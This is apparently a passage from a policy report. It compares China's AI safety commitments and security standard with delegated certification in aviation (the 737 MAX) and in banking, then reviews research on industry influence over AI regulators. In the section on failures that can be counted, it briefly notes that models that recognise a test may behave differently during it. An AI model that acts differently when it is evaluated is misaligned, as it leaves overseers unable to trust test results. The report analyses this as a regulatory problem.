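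### The bodies and the ministries behind them

CAICT, which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), provides the secretariat of the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), and its president is also the alliance's secretary-general. The alliance dates from 2017 and includes most of the country's top technology companies and universities, according to New America's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019). The alliance can't make binding rules. But *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) explains that MIIT guides its work and that industry initiatives in China usually follow government priorities closely.

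MIIT also set up its own AI standards committee, MIIT/TC1, in December 2024 to write standards for the industry. Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2025) calls it the ministry's first such committee. Its 41 members include executives from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI standardization technical committee* (2024). MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024) also lists the three big state telecom operators as members. The committee's founding plan, MIIT's *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, keeps companies out of the top posts by giving the chair to an "authoritative expert" and the deputy posts to research institutions. Company experts are ordinary members alongside academics. CAICT houses the secretariat and helps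 to fund it.

National standards for AI security come from a different committee, TC260, which belongs to the Standardization Administration of China. Companies help draft individual standards. TC260's most important AI standard supports rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in 2023.

China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit, as its counterpart to the UK institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and another MIIT research centre, but no commercial developer. Its legal relationship to the government is unclear, though an official of the state planning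 commission has publicly confirmed that the government backs it. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that in October 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own. It represents China at international meetings and advises the government, and it leaves testing to its members.

### The commitments of December 2024

The alliance published its AI Safety Commitments in December 2024 with 17 signatories. They were Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm, 360, ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, and two state telecom groups, China Mobile and China Telecom (through its AI company). The English text, China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), contains six promises:

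1. Set up a safety team with a named leader, define "realistic safety risk baselines", manage risk throughout a model's life, and take suitable precautions when releasing a model as open source.
2. Have specialists attack each model before its release or update to find weaknesses, and test large models in fields such as medicine, finance and law.
3. Protect training data from tampering, and protect users' data and business secrets from leaks.
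4. Monitor the hardware and software that AI systems run on, carry out regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins), and prepare for emergencies.
5. Tell the public about safety measures and about each model's abilities, limits and risks.
6. Study the risks of new applications, such as bias or "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

Some of the wording exactly matches that of the Seoul commitments, and Singer thinks they directly inspired the Chinese text. The Chinese text is more thorough on data and infrastructure, and it covers open-source releases, which matter to companies such as DeepSeek. But it has no equivalent of the Seoul risk thresholds. Singer suggests that such thresholds might have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

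The companies speak as "we" throughout, but CAICT, a ministry's research academy, drafted the text, according to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a Chinese-language report on AI safety governance. The report describes the alliance as the platform CAICT worked through. The companies may still have influenced the draft.

### What the companies have disclosed

By January 2026, 22 companies had signed the commitments. The main follow-up came in July 2025, when 18 of them disclosed 43 safety practices on a CAICT website, an average of 2.4 each. If each practice addressed one of the six promises, the average company reported on fewer than half of them.

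CAICT's report describes some of what signatories have done to meet the first promise. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on the risks of AI infrastructure and services. Tencent and Alibaba have set up bodies to oversee AI safety, and Alibaba has set product requirements for personal data, content, model security and intellectual property. These examples fit the promise of a team and a process reasonably well, but they give much less information about baselines. CAICT lists baselines among the subjects that companies disclosed, but its report uses OpenAI as the example of a developer deciding how much severe risk to accept.

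The fourth promise, on infrastructure, is easier to match with concrete measures. A Tencent laboratory has built a tool that scans 30 kinds of AI software component for weaknesses. iFlytek audits its code and runs penetration tests on its training platform and on the interfaces customers use to reach its models, looking for flaws such as unauthorised access. This is close to what the companies promised, and is also ordinary good practice for any firm that sells cloud software. CAICT doesn't report how many flaws the tests found or how quickly the companies fixed them.

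All of this is CAICT's account of what companies told it or made public. The report proposes adding tests later to confirm that disclosures are true. Until then, the scheme relies on self-assessment, much as the Seoul commitments do. MLex (2025) reported that several more Chinese developers had joined the Seoul commitments by February 2025. That October, Elmgren and colleagues found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

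### Additions in 2025 and 2026

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, CAICT and other CnAISDA members announced an expanded version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It adds a seventh promise, to cooperate internationally on safety and help spread the benefits of AI. The sixth promise now covers the misuse of AI in high-risk settings, which the first version didn't mention. But the new text drops the earlier reference to uncontrollable elements in agents and robots, which makes it weaker on AI that its developers can't control, at a time when agents were improving quickly.

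The companies made the 2024 promises in their own name, whereas "members of CnAISDA", meaning universities and state research bodies, made the 2025 ones. According to the 2025 text, CAICT leads the initiative.

Elmgren and colleagues thought it notable that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. A reader commented under their article that this was misleading because the framework was a plan for future work that companies hadn't yet signed. CAICT's announcement names no company signatories, so DeepSeek's absence probably means little.

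CAICT has also been building tests that could eventually be used to check whether the promises are kept. With more than 30 organisations from the alliance, it runs a safety benchmark for large models that has over a million test items and uses more than 20 attack methods. A 2025 revision added a category for frontier risks. In the same month as the framework, CAICT launched an initiative on the safety of open-source models with Ant Group, a UN agency and the British Standards Institution, according to City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025).

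The most consequential addition may be a new industry standard on managing the risks of AI systems, which CAICT mentions in its January 2026 report. CAICT is leading the project, which includes requirements for organisation, procedures and risk control, roughly the same areas as the first promise.

This route from pledge to rule has a precedent. Singer traces China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to recommendations and a "self-discipline" pledge that alliance working groups produced in 2019 and 2020. CAICT officials led those working groups too.

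### One standard, from drafters to regulators

Companies' contribution is clearer in China's security requirements for generative AI services than in the commitments. The 2023 rules from the Cyberspace Administration and its partner agencies listed what AI services must not produce, and developers of public chatbots and image generators had to register with the government. *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024, likens the process to licensing and counts 302 registered systems by the end of that year. The rules gave little detail on how to test a model, so officials and companies needed a method.

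TC260 circulated a first draft of its security requirements for generative AI services in October 2023, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. A finished technical document followed in February 2024 and a draft national standard in May. The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

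The Chinese text lists 41 organisations as drafters. Of these, 23 (56%) are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Companies make up a similar share of the American consortium and of Europe's JTC 21. Eleven of the 17 original signatories of the Safety Commitments took part, either directly or through a company in the same group. A state standards institute and the national computer emergency centre head the list, which also includes a research institute of the police ministry.

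The standard is full of engineering detail of the kind that people pick up by running a chatbot:

- A company must sample each source of training data and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.
- At least 90% of the model's answers in a test must be free of 31 listed risks. This applies to the raw output, before any filter.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and at most 5% of those it ought to answer.
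- The suggested test method calls for at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly, and at least 10,000 banned keywords, updated weekly.

The refusal rule shows where technical knowledge matters. The easiest way to stop a chatbot from saying something forbidden about Chinese politics is to make it refuse the whole subject. The standard prevents this by requiring that the questions a general chatbot should answer include some on China's political system, history and national heroes. Someone had to judge that a model could avoid forbidden content and still answer enough of these questions, and developers were best placed to know. The text doesn't record who proposed the target figures.

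The state had already decided what counts as a risk. The first 29 of the 31 items closely follow the 2023 rules, starting with subversion of state power and damage to the national image, then discrimination, unfair competition and violations of privacy. No item deals specifically with hacking, loss of control over a model, or help in making biological weapons, all risks that European developers must test for. CSET translated the May 2024 draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology*, and wrote in its introduction that the main aim was to prevent content that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

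The 90% threshold also treats all the risks alike. In a test of 1,000 questions, a model could give 100 bad answers and pass, whether they were regional insults or incitement to terrorism. The separate refusal test is stricter, but it covers only the 17 political and discrimination risks, which also get more test questions each than the others.

The standard is voluntary, as the "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, indicates, but a company can't easily ignore it, because it is meant to support registration, testing and evaluation, according to its introduction, and regulators can use it as a reference, according to its scope section. The company still does much of the checking itself and must, for example, organise its own new safety assessment after a major update. In its introduction to the final text, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), CSET questions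 whether officials can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

### Do companies or the state lead?

The lists of drafters are the best evidence that companies write the rules. Companies supply most of the drafters of the main security standard and have senior people on MIIT's committee. CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, among others, for their guidance and support with its 2026 report. The safety commitments are also undemanding, since companies choose their own baselines and face no penalty for missing them.

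One change to the security standard may have favored the companies. According to CSET, the February 2024 document added a clause requiring a security assessment of the supply chain for the hardware that models run on. The final standard has no such clause. Developers that depended on foreign chips had reason to want it removed. But officials may have dropped it for other reasons, such as covering the subject in another rule, and the standard includes no explanation for the change.

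The other reading, which more of the documents support, is that the state uses industry bodies to pass its own demands to companies. CAICT drafted the commitments, leads the follow-up and houses the secretariats of both the alliance and MIIT's committee. The government also decides which standards the committees should work on. MIIT wrote the national plan, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), with the Communist Party's cyberspace office and other agencies. Feng's *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent execs among Big Tech members* reports a target of 50 sets of AI standards by 2026. When MIIT's committee met in December 2025, the ministry's chief engineer told members to clarify their new tasks and use standards to drive technological progress, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*.

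The government and the companies often want the same thing, namely fast growth for Chinese AI, so the committee seats and soft promises don't show which side shaped the standards. A company would ask for a pledge without red lines, but a ministry in charge of industrial growth might also write one unprompted. Cases where their interests conflict are more useful, and political content is the clearest. The state got everything it wanted there, even though maintaining a list of 10,000 keywords and fine-tuning a model to discuss Chinese history without straying from the official line is expensive, and no developer would do it on this scale for commercial reasons. The hardware clause is the only visible case where companies may have prevailed, and the evidence for that is thin.

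So the state takes the lead in deciding what the rules are for, and companies probably have a good deal of influence over how to measure compliance and how much it costs. But the state relies less on developers for expertise than this division suggests, because it has its own laboratories. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models, which they ran with software from the UK institute. CAICT also runs tests, and reports that language models give false information in more than 10% of their answers. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of Chinese evaluations is sometimes unclear. Still, the laboratory's work covers the dangers that the security standard omits, and the government could turn it into requirements without waiting for companies to propose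 them.

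## Delegated certification in aviation and banking

Decades before any government set up an AI safety body, aviation and banking regulators let companies make official judgments about their own products, a form of delegated certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing engineers make safety findings on its behalf, and bank supervisors let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Outsiders can count plane crashes and loan defaults, so these industries offer firmer evidence about relying on company experts than AI does yet.

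### Boeing engineers acting for the FAA

The FAA has to certify a US-built airliner before airlines can fly it. Congress allows the FAA to delegate much of the checking to qualified people outside the agency, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. At Boeing these people, known as designees, test and inspect parts of an aircraft and decide whether those parts meet the FAA's rules. Boeing pays and supervises the designees.

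The main account of how delegated certification worked in aviation is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The FAA used to appoint each designee itself, and designees dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a 2005 rule, which took four years to come fully into effect, the FAA instead authorises the company, and an experienced company chooses and manages its own designees. Boeing had about 1,500 designees, whose contact with the FAA's specialists went through Boeing managers, partly to limit the number of queries reaching the agency.

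Manufacturers now do most of the work of certifying their own aircraft. In 2018, four US companies approved about 94% of the certification activities for their planes. That figure counts trivial and vital checks equally, and the FAA meant to delegate approval of low-risk, well-understood designs while keeping control of anything new or critical to safety. But on the 737 MAX, it delegated more to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 activities in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the plane.

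The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, of whom 24 were engineers and six were senior engineers. There were about 62 designees per engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designees said they had experienced "undue pressure". The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the same Boeing engineer sometimes worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA (Dowling, 2021, *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process*).

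### The 737 MAX flight-control software

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, which made it less stable in some extreme manoeuvres. To compensate, engineers added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could move the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wing met the air.

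In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeatedly recorded the finding in internal documents from 2015 on, but never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

In June 2013, Boeing staff discussed how to describe MCAS to outsiders. One wrote that if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost its customers money. The staff decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the software to others as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function. A Boeing designee, whose job was to represent the FAA, agreed to the plan.

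Boeing denies hiding the MCAS software. It told the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee that its employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to the FAA and foreign regulators and described it as new. The committee accepted that the FAA had received some information. But the inspector general found that Boeing's early briefings contained little detail and presented MCAS as a change to Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA's engineers didn't look at it closely.

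In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. After test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, the programme's leaders approved a new version on 30 March 2016 that worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The official hadn't heard about the redesign and said yes. The committee couldn't establish whether the pilot had heard about it.

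Courthouse News reports the inspector general's finding that FAA staff involved in flight tests learned of the changes to MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certifying the plane did not. Boeing also failed to update some of the certification papers to describe the expanded software, so the people assessing whether MCAS was dangerous were reading about the earlier, weaker version.

Doubts about MCAS stayed inside Boeing. In December 2015, a designee asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. The following June, another employee who worked with the designees asked what would happen if the sensor gave false data, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately.

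The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving two of the safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016, it accepted one and delegated the formal approval to Boeing. In January 2017, it returned the other for corrections and delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing too. It certified the plane on 8 March 2017.

A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157, bringing the total to 346. In both crashes, a false sensor reading caused MCAS to force the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

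For the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), specialists from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined the plane's approval. They believed that the FAA's technical staff would probably have demanded a special paper on MCAS if they had fully understood it, and that the paper would probably have exposed the danger. The FAA wrote 88 such papers on the MAX, but none on MCAS. The specialists were judging what might have happened, but they do this work themselves, and their judgment suggests that the agency had enough skill to catch the fault but lacked the information.

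The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification procedure, but that the FAA had still seriously misunderstood the software. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules. The foreign and American specialists concluded that as aircraft systems grow more complex, meeting every rule doesn't necessarily make a plane safe.

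### What the FAA took back

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, whose provisions each address something that went wrong with MCAS. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The agency approves individual designees again, and it can't delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* notes that the agency can also impose larger fines on a manufacturer that pressures designees.

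Two months after the act passed, the Department of Transportation OIG still wasn't sure that the FAA could spot the next serious problem at Boeing. The FAA accepted all 14 of the OIG's recommendations, and the OIG's website lists two as open. One concerns how the FAA assesses new technology in an old design, and the other would tighten procedures in the group that agreed to remove MCAS from the manual.

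The FAA also withdrew a separate delegation, the final check on each finished plane. It took over this check for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the second crash, and for the 787 in 2022, because of quality problems in its production. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did the check in alternate weeks. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the two were reaching similar findings, so the agency decided to return the check to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The change took effect on 20 July 2026, according to *US FAA to allow Boeing self certify ALL of its B737 MAX* (Corry, 2026).

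Having Boeing and the FAA alternate weeks was a sensible way to test whether the company could be trusted with the check, though Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA would compare results. But the restored power has little to do with the crashes, because MCAS was in the design of every MAX and even a perfect inspection of each finished plane would have passed it.

Taking the final check away from Boeing did not stop production faults either. In January 2024, a panel flew off a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air, while the FAA was clearing every new MAX itself. The agency then capped production at 38 a month and has since let it rise to 47. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, says that handing the final check back to Boeing frees inspectors to look for defects earlier in manufacturing. That may well be a better use of inspectors, provided they understand what they see.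 An inspector general's audit had found weaknesses in how the FAA oversaw 737 and 787 production, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth.

### How banks came to measure their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is mainly shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb the first losses. In 1988, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, set a common minimum of 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. The weights were crude, and a loan of 100 to any ordinary company counted in full and needed capital of 8, whether the borrower was a multinational or a company close to bankruptcy. A bank could therefore lend to riskier companies at higher interest without holding more capital.

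Large banks already had models that graded borrowers much more finely. Regulators let them use their own models for trading losses under rules agreed in 1996, and for ordinary loans under the Basel II accord of 2004. For each borrower, the bank estimates the probability of default within a year, and a formula turns the estimate into a capital requirement. A supervisor must approve the model before the bank can use it.

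Small changes in a bank's estimate of the probability of default can greatly reduce the capital it must hold. For a typical company loan of 100, the Basel II formula requires capital of about 7.4 if the estimate is 1% and about 5.6 if it is 0.5%. A bank that understates a 1% probability by half a percentage point therefore needs about a quarter less capital.

### Evidence from German and American loans

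In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig used loan records from the German central bank's credit register to test whether German banks did this. Banks moved to the new system one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own model and others under standard weights. The economists could then compare what the bank predicted with how many borrowers defaulted.

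Banks' regulatory risk estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the banks' own models had lower official risk weights than other loans, yet more of them defaulted and the banks lost more on them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the risk the official estimates left out.

The study covers the financial crisis, when even an honest bank's model would have predicted too few defaults if it was fitted to calmer years. The comparison with other loans at the same bank in the same years answers much of this objection, but not all of it, because banks had some say over which loans they moved first. Still, an honest forecasting error wouldn't explain the higher interest rates.

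In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each must estimate the probability that the borrower will default. Their estimates should be similar because the borrower is the same. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Matthew Plosser and João Santos, 2014) found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than the other banks did on the same loans. Across whole portfolios, the differences reached one percentage point, enough to improve a bank's main capital ratio by as much as 33%.

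The banks that gave more optimistic estimates of borrowers' risk were often short of capital, a pattern that honest disagreement between banks doesn't easily account for. Their estimates also did less to explain the interest rates they charged, another sign that the figures they gave regulators weren't the ones they used when lending.

In both the Boeing and banking failures, the company had better information than the regulator, as the case for delegation assumes, but that information didn't reach the regulator. At Boeing, this was partly because of confusion, since even the MAX's chief engineer approved the redesign without fully understanding it. At the banks, the cause looks more like self-interest.

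### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee's later correction kept the models but limited how far they could lower a bank's capital requirement. Under the reforms it agreed in 2017, a bank must also calculate its requirement with standard weights and hold at least 72.5% of the result. If standard weights require capital of 8 and the bank's model gives 4, the bank must hold the floor amount of 5.8 (0.725 × 8). The EU is phasing in the floor, which is 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030.

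| Bank's model says | Capital at the 2026 EU floor (55%) | Capital at the full floor (72.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |

*Standard weights require 8 in every row.*

The bank gains nothing from a model that puts its requirement below 5.8, but a bank that ought to hold 8 can still save up to 27.5% by understating its risk. The floor also penalises honest banks with safe loans. If the true figure is 4, the bank has to hold 45% more than it needs. In practice the floor applies to the bank's total and not to each loan, which reduces the penalty for a bank with a mixture of safe and risky lending.

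The supervisor can apply the floor without finding the error in the bank's model, because it needs only a rough figure of its own that the bank can't influence.

### The case for delegation

Neither regulator could easily have done the work itself. The FAA would have needed to hire enough engineers to replace a large share of Boeing's 1,500 designees, all of whom knew the company's aircraft as well as its own staff did. Aviation authorities around the world delegate for the same reason. In the formal model of advice, too, when the company's bias is small, a regulator does better to delegate the decision than to hear the company's advice and then decide for itself.

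Aviation's long-term safety record is also very good. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and credited the FAA's certification process with a major role. By the FAA's count, deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in the 20 years before the Lion Air crash, while the agency was delegating more and more.

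The record doesn't prove that delegation made flying safer, because pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance also affect the number of crashes. Safety might have improved as much with more FAA engineers. The American figures also leave out crashes of FAA-certified aircraft flown by foreign airlines. In May 2019, the FAA's acting head correctly told foreign officials that US airlines had had "one fatality in 10 years". That figure excluded two crashes of an aircraft model the FAA had certified, the second only two months earlier, because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian.

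Still, delegation seems to have worked for most aircraft most of the time. It failed when a company had a strong commercial reason to play down something new and the regulator's staff were too few or too poorly informed to notice.

### Standards that AI lacks

Under the FAA's written guidance, the failure of a single component shouldn't cause a catastrophe, but MCAS depended on a single sensor. Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS as too mild to require a second sensor. An FAA engineer who questioned that rating could have cited the guidance, and Boeing would have had to respond.

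An official who questions an AI developer's rating has far fewer agreed limits to cite than one who questions an aircraft manufacturer's. AI developers generally decide both how dangerous a test result is and how much danger is acceptable, and the EU's system of self-assessment leaves most of that decision to them. A developer could therefore make the same mistake as Boeing without violating any agreed limit.

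AI also has no equivalent of the standard weights that make the banking floor possible. The closest is the EU's threshold for training computation, a crude measure that doesn't depend on the company's view of its own model. But the threshold only determines which rules apply to a model, and doesn't give officials a second estimate of how dangerous the model is.

### Failures that someone can count

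Bank regulators can check a model's predictions against actual outcomes. Suppose a bank predicts that 1% of its borrowers will default in a year and the true rate is 1.5%. If defaults were independent, about 1,600 loans would be enough to distinguish the gap from chance at two standard errors. Defaults tend to cluster in recessions, so the number needed is higher, but a large bank has many thousands of loans and gets new results every year.

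Plane crashes are rare but hard to miss, and investigators can usually find the cause from the flight recorders. They quickly identified MCAS, an automated flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, as a major factor in the Lion Air crash. Even so, the MAX kept flying until a second crash more than four months after the first.

Some AI failures are easy to see, such as the break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026. But the catastrophes that most worry governments haven't happened, so there is no observed rate to compare with a developer's prediction. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, there would be a 99% chance that officials saw none in a decade, just as they would with a perfectly safe model. Officials therefore have to rely on tests instead of experience, and models that recognise a test can behave differently in it.

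### Who pays for a mistake

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines, to settle a US criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA about MCAS. It also faced lawsuits from victims' families, and regulators around the world grounded its best-selling plane. Banks that underestimate their risks lose their shareholders' money first, although governments rescued several of the largest in 2008.

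The threat of such losses didn't prevent either failure, which suggests that liability alone may not keep AI developers careful. The threat is also weaker in AI for now. After a plane crash, investigators can use the wreckage and flight recorder to trace a fault to the manufacturer. If a criminal uses a model to help plan an attack, a court has to decide how much the model contributed and whether the developer should have prevented it, and there are few precedents. Some jurisdictions are making claims easier. An EU directive covering products sold after 9 December 2026 treats software as a product, so injured people can claim compensation without proving negligence.

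### Powers and staff

The FAA had the legal power to keep any part of the certification for itself, demand documents and refuse to approve the plane. It chose to delegate two of the MCAS analyses. Bank supervisors can likewise refuse a model or withdraw their approval.

The UK institute and the US center have no such powers of their own, so in this respect they are weaker than the regulators that failed. The EU's AI Office is closer to those regulators, since it can now demand a model's weights and fine a developer that misleads it. But it doesn't approve models before release, so an AI developer can file its report with the Office and launch the same day, whereas a company that tells the FAA too little risks delaying its product.

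The EU unit for advanced models has 36 people to cover all the developers on the market, fewer than the 45 the FAA had for Boeing alone, and the FAA could also call on other specialists. The UK institute, however, has more than 100 technical staff, compared with the FAA's 24 engineers. They also run their own tests, while the FAA's engineers relied largely on Boeing's documents for MCAS.

The FAA's engineers probably would have understood MCAS if someone had described it to them properly, because aircraft controls are a mature subject. But nobody fully understands why a large AI model behaves as it does, so officials might still be unable to judge the danger even if a developer disclosed everything it knew.

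Designees are the weakest part of the American aviation system, but they are still a safeguard that AI lacks. A Boeing designee has a formal duty to the FAA, although working alongside Boeing managers may make that duty awkward. An employee who runs safety tests at an AI developer generally works only for the developer.

### Where the comparison fails

Airlines and passengers can take an FAA certificate to mean that the state considers an aircraft safe. Governments give no such assurance about AI models, and the UK institute expressly refuses to. The British and US governments have not delegated the approval of AI models, because they never took it on. If one of the UK institute's tests misses a danger, that is still a failure, but fewer people will have relied on the result.

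Aircraft and loans also change slowly enough for regulators to develop stable rules for them. The first 737 dates from 1967, so regulators could compare the MAX with half a century of earlier versions. An AI developer may replace its leading model within months, and the new model may have abilities that nobody has regulated before. Much of what makes delegation tolerable in aviation, including the trust a company earns over decades, has not had time to develop in AI.

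Outsiders can also test a released AI model for themselves, whereas passengers couldn't inspect MCAS and most pilots didn't know it existed. That advantage disappears when a company uses a model only in-house, because everyone who knows what the system does then works for the company that built it, as with MCAS before the first crash.

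## Whether company input has informed governments or captured them

A government body that tests AI should look for the severe dangers the evidence points to, pass its findings to people who can act on them, and publish as much as security allows. By that standard, and on the public record, companies have mostly informed the UK institute rather than captured it. The US center has lost its independence, but more to the White House than to the companies whose AI it tests. The clearest signs of companies getting their way come from decisions that politicians made at a level above both bodies.

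### What experts thought in early 2024

The most detailed interview study of industry influence on US AI policy is almost three years old. Kevin Wei held its 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staffers, five with researchers and ten with people from civil society, four of them in Europe. He showed the experts a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Wei and colleagues then counted the interviews in which each one came up as important:

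| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies promote their own safety policies as the model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund laboratories and supply computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Developers withhold details of their training data |
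| Status | 7 | Officials defer to engineers and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor articles and co-host events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm promises money to like-minded candidates |
| Information overload | 1 | Industry sends NIST a large number of comments |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies may be slowing down standards committees |

The counts show what these experts worried about, which may differ from what changed policy. Most didn't think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had. They mainly feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. They also had no shared idea of success. Between them they named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more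 than seven.

A former congressional staffer said the same witness can both inform and mislead. In the staffer's example, a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who were experts on cybercrime to a hearing, where they gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited the company. The staffer also said that companies like to argue over technical details, where legislators are bound to lose, much as they would lose an argument with the military about its own statistics.

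The study has large gaps, most of which Wei and colleagues acknowledge. They contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, didn't choose their experts at random, and left out ways industry influence might benefit the public. The study also came too early to provide much evidence about government AI safety bodies. The UK institute was about three months old, the US consortium was just starting, and no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

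### What later studies found

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) looked at how companies use safety research in arguments about regulation. In 2023, OpenAI told the US government that methods for evaluating risk were "nascent" and that officials should concentrate on improving them. A year later, Anthropic, responding to a California safety bill, SB 1047, called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge think such arguments steer governments towards voluntary standards that companies control, and make companies the technical authority on what counts as safe.

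They don't claim that the tests are useless or the companies insincere. Their evidence is what companies wrote, so it can't show whether any official was persuaded. The companies' premise that the science is immature is true, and the UK institute itself says that current safety methods have serious limitations. But immature science could equally support a cautious rule, such as making a developer wait until it can show that a model is safe, and companies chose the conclusion that left them free to continue.

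The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that the US center's testing agreements prove companies had persuaded the government to regulate AI "in lockstep with and led by industry-centered expertise". It points out that much of the industry fought SB 1047, a California bill that proposed basic documentation and review duties for the largest companies. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. The contrast between the testing agreements and this opposition suggests that many companies prefer testing they can refuse. It is weaker evidence about the US center, which had no part in California's decision.

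The largest study so far, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), covers comments that people and organisations sent to US agencies in 40 consultations related to AI. Four researchers at the University of Washington removed duplicates and attachments shorter than two pages, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

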